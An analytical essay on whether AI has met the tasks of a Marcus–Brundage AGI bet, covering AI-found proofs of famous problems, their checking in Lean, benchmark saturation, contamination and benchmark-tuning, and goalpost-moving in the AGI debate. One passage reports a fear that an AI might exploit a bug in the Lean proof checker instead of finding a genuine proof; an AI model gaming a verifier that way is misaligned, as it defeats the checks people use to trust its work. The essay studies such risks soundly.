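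Cleverer methods exist, but all the earlier ones still took a time that grew like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that Fortnow writes with Bill Gasarch, explains the hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that this is unavoidable. There is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every method needs time of at least

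2^(*cn*)

The AI found a method that eventually does better than this for any *c*, however small. Apart from a much smaller factor, the time in OpenAI's version grows no faster than

2^(constant × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, but this happens extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million guests is still about 97% of *n*, compared with about 39% for the best older methods. It falls to 13% only when the number of guests has about 3,000 digits. The discovery therefore overturns a belief about what is possible, but it has no practical use for guest lists of realistic size.

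#### How much did people do?

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day after OpenAI's announcement. The paper states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. People had posed the question decades earlier, and presumably someone at Anthropic gave it to the model, but the bet could not reasonably require much less human involvement than that.

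The run probably also stayed within the bet's suggested limit of $1 million. Even at the very high price of $1,000 per million tokens, 14 million tokens would cost $14,000, not counting any failed attempts. The spending on Navier–Stokes may have exceeded the limit, since the newsletter Understanding AI reported that OpenAI had spent millions on solving it.

People did much more of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas, first in a simplified setting and then in one that resembled it. From there, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when he took up an idea in one of OpenAI's newly released results, to 16 November. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises that Alpöge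 is an exceptionally talented mathematician and concludes that current AI couldn't have done it alone.

Marcus is right about Alpöge's contribution, but his conclusion goes further than the evidence. Alpöge guided the AI, and we don't know what would have happened if he hadn't. The proof still fails the bet's condition, which concerns how a discovery was made. OpenAI's October results are better candidates because most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

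#### Did the results shift a paradigm?

A discovery can be very difficult without changing how researchers think. Mathematicians had long assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers already explored its consequences. They prized the problem partly because they expected a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new link between separate areas, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained in an interview quoted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

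Nobody could tell straight away whether this proof had provided one, because Alpöge released it only as about 17 million lines of computer code. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the proof. Marcus wrote two days after the release that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts. Early opinions differed, and some number theorists were already discussing what the proof's ideas might lead to.

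The proof has since become much easier to study. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. It is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. It is too early to say whether the proof is paradigm-shifting.

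The Exponential Time Hypothesis has a stronger claim to have been a paradigm. Researchers had assumed it to show that many other problems are hard. For example, it implied that finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another takes exponential time. That argument and many like it no longer have any support. People also understood the refutation quickly. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another.

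Another October result is a useful test of whether AI only searches faster than people. It concerns how many colours you need to colour every point of an infinite sheet of paper so that no two points exactly one centimetre apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven (Gasarch, 2026, *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*). In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four, using an arrangement of 1,581 points that needs at least five colours.

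When Gasarch heard that OpenAI's system had ruled out five colours, he assumed it had found a bigger arrangement. Instead, it proved that if any colouring with five colours existed, one of a particular well-behaved kind would exist too, and then that no colouring of that kind exists. Mathematicians had studied well-behaved colourings before, but using them to draw a conclusion about all colourings was new. People would credit this kind of idea to a good mathematician's imagination, though it isn't a paradigm shift.

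#### Does mathematics count as science?

If "Nobel-caliber" refers only to the importance of the work, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would easily qualify, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. However, Marcus and Brundage wrote "scientific discoveries", which most people would take to mean discoveries about the natural world.

A proof can be both mathematics and science. Roger Penrose shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for showing mathematically that black holes follow from Einstein's theory of gravity. The Navier–Stokes solution is the AI result closest to this, because the equations describe real liquids. But real liquids consist of molecules, and engineers already knew that the equations only approximate them, so we probably learn very little about water from the solution, although we do learn about the equations. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis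 concerns what any computer could do, which some people would call science and others mathematics.

The judges have broad discretion, so they could accept mathematics. If they do, and they consider the Exponential Time Hypothesis important enough, it alone gives AI a good chance of passing. AI needs a different kind of evidence if the judges insist on the natural sciences.

#### Laboratory science

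AI has already contributed to a Nobel Prize in a laboratory science. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It changed the way many biologists work, so it meets two parts of the bet's wording. But the bet also requires the AI to make the discovery itself. In this case, a team of people made the discovery by spending years designing and building AlphaFold2 for that one purpose.

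Two systems from 2025 came closer to doing a scientist's thinking. Google's AI co-scientist suggested how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and its leading suggestion matched what a team at Imperial College London had found but not yet published. The match is less striking because the system had access to an earlier paper by the team that contained an important part of the answer. FutureHouse's Robin proposed treating a common cause of blindness with an existing eye drug. It chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while people did the lab work. Both results were useful, but neither was close to the level of work that wins a Nobel Prize.

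These examples are more than a year old, and AI improved enormously in mathematics over the same period. Marcus argues that we shouldn't expect similar progress in biology. Alpöge and Claude relied on proof-checking software and a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built up over years, and Marcus points out that biology has no equivalent. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

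The two agree more than they seem to, since both think success depends on testing. A computer can reject a faulty proof in minutes, but a biology experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. AI may therefore produce excellent hypotheses long before anyone can confirm a great discovery among them. Because the bet ends in December 2027, that delay could matter as much as the quality of the ideas.

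### Converting published proofs

For the last task, an AI must rewrite "arbitrary" published proofs, meaning whichever ones the judges pick, in a formal language that a computer can check.

Published proofs leave out many steps that the author says are clear or follow by a standard argument, and expects the reader to fill in. A computer can't be relied on to fill them in, so every step has to be spelled out. For example, a textbook might treat it as obvious that the sum of two even numbers is even. To formalise this, a mathematician defines an even number as some whole number added to itself, then shows that the sum of two such numbers, *r* + *r* and *s* + *s*, equals (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), which fits the definition.

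Most of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker that dates from 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean appeals to mathematicians because they otherwise have to check their work repeatedly for tiny errors that could ruin a proof. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems that people have already formalised, so new proofs can build on them.

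A program that Lean accepts may still prove the wrong thing. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a bigger worry than bugs in Lean. If someone defined "even number" incorrectly, Lean would happily accept a correct proof about the wrong numbers. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore reports four checks of Alpöge's code:

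- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. Experts had already examined it, because it was part of Mathlib.
- The code compiles, which dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check has become more important now that AI writes such long proofs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people feared an AI might exploit a bug in Lean because that would be easier than finding a proof. He had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to, but AI did help people find several bugs in 2026. He wrote a checker, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false result, and it accepted Alpöge's code. Checking is also quick. According to the log in Sutherland (2026),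 *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, one independent checker checked the entire proof in about 28 minutes.

#### The largest formalisations

Alpöge's 17 million lines are more than eight times the length of Mathlib, and Williams thinks they probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written. Most of that length was unnecessary, since the 76,000-line version proves the same theorems. The result is still remarkable, because the task was slow and difficult for human experts.

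AI has formalised many other new results. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra formalised OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, which a more capable internal model had produced. There are also Lean versions of the result about colouring the plane, both companies' refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a faster method for multiplying matrices.

However, formalising didn't always keep up with discovery. OpenAI formalised only some of its October proofs. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working with Alpöge on a rival approach to Navier–Stokes, held back one result in September because its check in Lean had not finished.

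#### New proofs and old ones

All of these examples concern new proofs, mostly by AI. The bet requires AI to formalise proofs that other people have published, which is harder in one important way because someone else has chosen both the theorem and the argument. An AI that formalises its own work can choose the problem and change the argument whenever a step is awkward, as long as it reaches the same theorem.

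Torres summarises a paper by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes solution didn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof could be valid and still give no assurance that the written argument works. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has a smaller mismatch, where the Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper does.

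The wording suggests that the judges shouldn't accept a valid proof that takes a different route from the paper's, since the AI must convert the proof and not just confirm the theorem. This stricter reading is also more useful to mathematicians, who often want to know whether a particular argument is sound. But it is harder to judge, because Lean can confirm only that the proof is valid, and someone has to read both versions to decide whether it follows the paper.

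The Riemann proof is nevertheless good evidence that AI can formalise published mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, most of which was not in Mathlib. Rubinstein's check found that the theorems in Alpöge's code depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions that ordinary Lean proofs use, so the code couldn't have assumed those results without proof. Alpöge and Claude must therefore have formalised proofs of a great deal of published mathematics. But they could choose which results to use and how to prove them, and nearly all of it served number theory. An arbitrary paper might come from geometry, where proofs sometimes rely heavily on pictures.

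The papers in the bet should also be easier than this because they may rely only on results in or close to existing libraries. An AI that can formalise 50 years of number theory should be able to convert most such papers. But the test allows no failures in 20 papers, and one careless step in an otherwise sound paper could cause a failure.

AI may be able to help with that problem too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft, but within about eight hours of its posting, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it. No system can faithfully convert a proof that doesn't work, but a system that identified the faulty step would do what mathematicians most want.

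AI can probably do this task for most papers within the bet's budget, and it is closer to passing this task than the ones on books or screenplays. The judges could find out whether it could pass by choosing 20 suitable papers now and asking a developer to try.

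## Why fixed task sets date

A task set can stop being useful even if it never changes. AI systems may improve until they all score about the same. The answers may get into their training data, or developers may tune their systems to the test's format and quirks. The world and the tools can also change, so that completing a task no longer shows what it did when the task was written. A rising score alone isn't enough to tell which of these has happened.

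### When the best systems all score alike

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. If five models each get 98 or 99 out of 100 easy questions right, a single mistake can decide which ranks first.

Bunched scores are a bigger problem for a benchmark, whose purpose is to compare AI systems, than for a challenge task set. If every leading model can follow a new film as well as a typical viewer, the film task has served its purpose. But scores can also bunch together because a test is too coarse to show real differences, which is easy to mistake for mastery.

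Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, most of them widely used. They analysed 14 properties of each, such as age, size, who wrote the questions and whether they are public. They rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated, on an index from 0 to 1.

The index compares the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best model's, *s*₅. A small gap between them could be luck, so the researchers first estimate how uncertain the gap is:

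uncertainty = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m*)

Here *m* is the number of questions after a discount. By default it is the square root of the real number, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as having about 32. Dividing the gap by the uncertainty gives *R*, and then

index = e^(−*R*²)

If the two models have the same score, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or more, and very high when it is 0.9 or more.

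Suppose the best model gets 92% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 90%. The result depends almost entirely on the discount:

| | With the default discount | With all 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions counted | 32 | 1,000 |
| Uncertainty of the gap | 7.2 points | 1.3 points |
| *R* | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| Index | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Label | very high saturation | low saturation |

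The same scores on the same test can therefore count as saturated or not. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the discount from their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only about 11 of the 60 kept the same label. Removing the discount can only lower an index, so fewer benchmarks would count as saturated. The index is a reasonable way to rank benchmarks, but the finding that "nearly half" are saturated depends heavily on the discount the researchers chose.

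The discount was chosen because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands. Without it, a very large benchmark would look unsaturated because of a gap too small for anyone to care about. It would be clearer to state the smallest difference that matters to users and check whether the test can detect it.

Even the label "low" is questionable in this example. Under the researchers' 95% rule, a gap counts as real only if *R* is above 1.96, and here *R* is 1.56. But the formula ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. If they disagreed on only 40 of the 1,000 and the better model was right on 30 of those, its lead would be very unlikely to be luck. That calculation requires each model's answers to individual questions, which leaderboards often leave out.

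The index also can't show whether models are near the highest possible score, because it treats the best score so far as the maximum. LiveBench, a general benchmark whose organisers regularly add new questions, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79%. The researchers call this stagnation, and a better model could still score clearly higher. LiveBench's index would be about 0.70 even without the discount, so its top scores are close together.

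Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend was not statistically significant, but age and size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the properties together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions.

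Benchmarks written or chosen by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. This is encouraging for anyone planning to hire experts, but it doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay difficult. The researchers' examples of resistant benchmarks include ARC-AGI, whose third version was almost impossible for AI at first but had a perfect score about nine months later. Age distorts some of the other comparisons. For example, multilingual benchmarks seemed more resistant than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average.

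Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to settle the matter. If privacy halved the chance of saturation from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. A private test may also saturate because AI has become better at the task, which privacy can't prevent.

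### When the answers leak

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. When someone publishes a test, other people copy it and discuss the answers, and some of that text ends up in training data. A model can then score well by remembering the answers.

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports using GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about these tasks. Each model could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task description for at least some of them. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID.

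OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks). Those tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that had not memorized the solutions would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%. Some of the hidden tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. A good programmer would fail such a test, but a model that remembered the original repair could pass it, so beyond a certain point higher scores probably reflected better memory.

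Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test questions and delete them, but reworded versions are much harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded duplicates in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched a 1% sample of the general text and all of the more specialised data from later in training. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

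The researchers then measured the effect by training Olmo on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half it hadn't seen. The gain was still 10 to 11 points when reworded questions made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, which the researchers estimate is the rate in real training data. But Olmo hardly improved on a related test about detective stories, so it may have learned how to handle MuSR questions rather than how to reason.

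The evidence for that last step is fairly weak. Olmo got 28% on the detective test, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues also found no MuSR duplicates in the real training data. Their experiment shows how much a small amount of leakage can raise scores, but not how much it has inflated published ones.

*BenchChecker* (2026) tries to estimate that inflation. It identifies contaminated tasks in programming benchmarks, removes them and recalculates the scores. The scores of the top ten systems fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on a related benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench. These percentages are relative, so an 11.8% fall would take a score of 80% to about 71%.

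*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that such estimates rest on assumptions, for example about when a model's training data ends and how to interpret its output. It also notes that comparing scores on an old test and a new one can't isolate the effect of memorization, because the new tasks may be harder. Some newer tests seem less affected by memorization. When *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared AI agents' successful solutions with the original human ones, the agents didn't seem to be copying.

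### When developers tune to the test

A developer can tune a model to a test without giving it the answers, just as a teacher can drill pupils in the kind of essay an examiner likes. The scores rise, but the pupils may not write any better outside the exam.

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 11 speech recognition models. The popular benchmark VoxPopuli uses recordings from the European Parliament, and its official transcripts contain many mistakes. If a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President" and the transcript has only "Mr President", a model that writes down every word loses marks. The highest-scoring models often made the same mistakes as the transcripts. These models also supplied the right number where the researchers had silenced the recording.

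The models could recognize the missing words, since they often transcribed them correctly from a short clip or when an unfamiliar voice spoke the same sentence. About 3% of the words in the official transcripts are wrong, so a perfect transcriber would be marked wrong on those words and could score lower than a model that had learned the errors.

Memorization may explain part of this, because 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training section of a widely used version of VoxPopuli. Spelling is a clearer example of tuning. VoxPopuli always uses "Mr", while LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobook recordings, uses "Mister". *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports that some models tend to use whichever spelling matches the benchmark. It also found that different checks caught different models, so passing one check is not much reassurance. Lebryk and colleagues work for Hume AI, a voice AI company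 with an interest in showing that the usual rankings are unreliable, but they published their code, so rivals can check the results.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming. Some models that developers had trained further for a popular benchmark did no better on other coding tasks than the models they started from, and two did worse. But the paper found little evidence that the rankings of general-purpose models change from one coding benchmark to another. Training for a benchmark is therefore a bigger worry when comparing specialised models, or models with similar scores, than when general-purpose models differ widely.

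### When a task no longer means the same thing

The simplest reason a fixed task set dates is that facts change. The European Union had 28 members until Britain left in 2020, so an answer key written before then would count a model's correct answer of 27 as wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) treats outdated knowledge as a separate problem from saturation and contamination.

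New tools can change what a task tests. With internet access, a model can look up how a human fixed a bug instead of working it out. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation blocks network access during this test and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix. FrontierMath had a similar problem with the model that found a shortcut in an old paper.

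Better tools can also raise a model's score without changing the model, as OpenAI's harness did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Someone comparing the model's two scores without knowing about the harness would conclude that the model had improved enormously.

Organisers have to choose the permitted tools to suit the claim they are testing. A test of useful work should probably allow AI to look up existing solutions, but a test of whether it can diagnose an unfamiliar fault should not. A client who wants a bug fixed, for example, will be happy if the programmer finds an existing repair. The human baseline can also become outdated. In the Vals AI comparison described earlier, the lawyers could use anything except generative AI. That rule was sensible, but fewer lawyers work that way every year.

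### What the remedies cost

Hiding the questions makes direct copying much harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. FutureHouse could estimate the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam only because most of the questions were public. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to private tests. It proposes publishing the internal numbers that a model produces when it reads a question, in a form that other models could answer from but not train on. This would require an accurate translation between different models' internal numbers, and outsiders usually can't feed such numbers into a commercial model.

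Organisers can also keep replacing the questions. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates a new biology test every month from papers published after a model's release. A question might be whether a certain protein affects a certain feature of a cell, and the answer comes from the paper's summary. Each test gives only temporary protection against models having seen the answers, because a newer model may have trained on the same papers. Some findings may also have appeared online in draft before the journal published them.

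The main drawback of refreshing the questions is that results become harder to compare over time. If one model gets 60% on the 2025 questions and another gets 70% on the 2026 questions, the second set may just have been easier. Organisers can run the old model, if it is still available, on the new questions, or reuse some of the old questions, though these may have leaked by then. Testing people on every new set is a better check, but it means paying them each time.

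Yang and colleagues keep costs down by having AI write the questions, filter them and mark the answers. Three experts reviewed 200 of the questions and mostly agreed with the filter. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) generates questions from textbooks. One AI model works out a chain of reasoning and then writes a question that requires it, and another model checks each step. In random samples, experts found errors in 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance questions. Both rates are below the 6.5% found in MMLU, a widely used exam that people compiled.

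Generated questions still require expert time, and the experts spent about 60 hours on each of the two fields. The models that wrote and checked the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also took the test. If both misunderstand a topic in the same way, the answer key may count their mistake as correct. The experts looked closely at questions that either model got wrong, but that would miss a mistake both models shared. A textbook question may also have many reworded duplicates in training data, as the Olmo study found for basic programming exercises.

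Unsolved problems avoid leakage almost completely, because there is no answer to leak. The AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 show how convincing success on them can be. But each problem can be used only once, because after one system's solution is published, the next system can read it and the two can't be compared fairly. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the problem may have no solution that anyone could find. The only human baseline is that nobody has solved the problem yet.

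It may eventually be best to retire a test, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for this when the test is designed. Otherwise people may keep using it long after it has stopped working. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often models produce offensive text, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that it was still widely used after 2024.

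Rules set in advance also make it harder for a competitor to retire a test when that suits it. OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified and later led the call to abandon it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, giving the company a possible strategic reason to reject it. OpenAI's evidence was good and showed that its own model had also memorised tasks, but an independent body would have been a better judge. Retiring a test also ends a record of progress that may have taken years to build. Publishing every model's answer to every question would let organisers replace only those that are no longer useful, but it would also make the remaining questions more likely to leak.

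### How a mixed set ages

Several tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list can use new material for each test. The bet doesn't name a film, so the judges can choose one that came out last week, after the model's training ended, and the answers can't have leaked into the training data. The judges still have to keep the model away from reviews. They should also avoid remakes and adaptations of famous novels, because a familiar plot has much the same effect as a reworded duplicate in the training data. The novel and video game tasks have the same advantage. New material also limits how far developers can tune a model to the test.

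Films differ in difficulty, so a system that follows a simple comedy in 2026 and fails on a complicated thriller in 2027 hasn't necessarily got worse. The judges could ask a group of ordinary viewers the same questions about each film and compare the system with them. This is easy for films but practically impossible for Nobel-calibre discoveries, because people can't make those on request.

A task's wording can date even when its material is fresh. In December 2024, "without inventing cases" was a demanding requirement for a legal brief because models often wrote citations from memory. A program can now check every citation, so this requirement mostly tests whether someone has connected a database. The requirement to be persuasive has dated much less. Similarly, writing 10,000 lines of code sounded like a major undertaking when people had to type them, but AI has since rebuilt longer programs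 for a few hundred dollars.

The task of converting mathematical proofs may change without anyone noticing, because which papers qualify depends on what the existing formal libraries contain. As AI helps to fill those libraries, more papers will qualify and a system will have more finished work to build on. By the end of 2027, the bet's unchanged wording could describe a noticeably different test.

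It is tempting to assume that the easy end of a mixed set ages first. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple model of why this might happen. In their model, how well a test question separates the best systems is

φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when the question is about as hard as the best systems can manage, and it falls when the question is much easier or much harder. Exposure runs from 0 for a fresh question to 1 for one that leakage or tuning has made useless. As AI improves, easy questions are the first to stop separating systems. Organisers must then pay experts for harder ones, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster and faster. Islam and colleagues, for example, kept only their hard questions because the easy and medium ones revealed so little about the differences between models.

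Leakage affects easy and hard tasks differently. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data. But *BenchChecker* found that removing contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified lowered the scores of all ten leading systems by more than 20% on bugs that would take a person one to four hours to fix, and by less than 10% on those that would take under an hour. These findings are compatible because a model that can already fix a simple bug gains little from having seen the answer, but it may fail on a hard bug unless it has seen the answer.

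However, "easy" in Esposito and Zhang's model has to mean easy for AI, and a mixed set sorts its tasks by how hard they are for people. The two often differ. AI has nearly finished both FrontierMath, which most adults couldn't attempt, and the ARC-AGI-3 games, which ordinary people can play. On the ten-task list, the tasks AI can probably do include one that is easy for people, answering questions about a new novel, and one that is hard for them, converting most published proofs.

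A computer can check the results of FrontierMath, the games and the formal proofs, so developers can let a model try such a task millions of times and reward it whenever it succeeds. This costs far more when a person has to read a whole novel to judge each attempt. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that tasks with automatic checks will usually go out of date first, whether they are easy or hard. Tasks that need human judges may last longest, but their results are also the easiest to dispute.

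## Whether the criteria have been moved, and by whom

People on both sides of the AGI debate accuse each other of moving the goalposts. A criterion shift is a change in what counts as success, made after someone has stated the original criterion. Many shifts are reasonable, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

A person who changes a criterion may only be clarifying a vague term. Two friends who bet on whether it will rain on Saturday might agree on Friday that drizzle counts. A person may also replace a test that doesn't measure what they wanted. After the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges by dodging their questions, Marcus had good reason to propose a test that a program couldn't pass that way. A change is suspicious when someone makes the criterion harder because AI has met it or is about to, or makes it easier in order to announce a success.

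We can't see people's motives for changing a criterion, but the record usually contains some clues. These include whether the change reversed an existing result, whether the person had given the same reason before that result, whether they admit that AI met the old criterion, and whether they have any evidence against the old test besides the fact that a machine passed it.

A person can honestly change their mind about a test after AI passes it, because evidence that the test was poor can come late. Researchers once placed chess at the core of human thought. The machines that mastered it could do very little else, whereas any person who plays chess well can also hold a conversation. This was evidence that chess had been a poor test, and nobody could have had it until a machine played well.

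### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the pattern in which whatever AI achieves stops counting as intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander described a version of it in *My Bet* (2022). In his version, a company releases an impressive AI system, and a critic, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at some trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger system then does them, and the critics find slightly less trivial tasks that it can't do.

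Alexander tested this on nine prompts that Marcus had used in 2020 to show the weaknesses of the language model GPT-2. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. A later version of GPT-3 got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly one marks them. It also scored four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander also tried questions similar to those in the first set, to check that OpenAI hadn't simply added Marcus's examples.

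These results are weaker than they look, because Marcus chose prompts that the older models had failed. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model is right half the time and a critic collects nine questions it got wrong, it will typically get four or five of them right on a second attempt without having improved. The newer model was certainly better, but Alexander gives no second attempt by the older models for comparison.

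In a reply that Alexander quotes, Marcus accepted that any given example was now more likely to get a correct answer, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Alexander had already conceded that the problem might remain, using the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot that would start the conversation again if you typed "Hello" after an hour. Its developers could have fixed that fault without giving it anything like human intelligence.

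The AI effect is a fair complaint against a critic who only lists failures, because the critic could still deny that AI was intelligent after it had overcome them all. It is a weaker complaint against someone who commits in advance to what would change their mind. Marcus has listed failures and also made such commitments. His film task dates from 2014 and was still on his lists in 2022 and 2024, with much the same questions about characters and motives. If he had changed his criteria whenever AI improved, it would be odd for this task to have lasted more than ten years.

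### Legg and Marcus in 2023

In 2023 Shane Legg wrote on social media that by AGI he meant AI better than typical humans at "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do". He thought such AI was not too far off. He added that some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it, and that this showed how much progress AI had made. Marcus replied that Legg himself had moved the bar, and compared the change to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

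Legg's earlier words don't settle the matter. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Ben Goertzel popularised the term in a 2007 book, at Legg's suggestion, and wanted a system that could solve general problems "in the same sense that a human can". *Shane Legg*, a biographical article, defines AGI as AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. Both phrases are ambiguous about which human is meant. "Any task a human can do" could mean the tasks an ordinary person can manage, or every task that at least one person can manage, including discoveries that win Nobel Prizes.

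In 2022 Legg had also said he was happy with Marcus's definition, which required resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond human intelligence. That definition didn't specify which human either. In 2023 Legg chose the more lenient of two readings that the phrase had always allowed. This was a clarification, although it was convenient for his forecast that AGI would arrive soon. Marcus had a better point about reliability, which the 2022 definition included and Legg's new one did not.

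Marcus said he hadn't changed his own criteria, and at that time he was largely right. Two of his five tasks from 2022, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and converting proofs, were already beyond most people. He pointed out that Metaculus had posted the tasks and the Long Now Foundation had offered to host the bet, so others evidently thought the criteria were reasonable.

Marcus claimed that in 2022 "we all took for granted" that AGI meant more than beating ordinary humans. But his own pass mark didn't require more than that, since AI could have met it with only the film, novel and unfamiliar kitchen tasks.

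Marcus also seemed to ask for more reliability than he had in 2022. He compared AGI to a calculator, which we expect to be right every time. People aren't, so a system with reliability only "comparable" to theirs would meet his definition but fail this new standard. He added, though, that a good system should decline to do what it can't do, which is a much more human kind of reliability.

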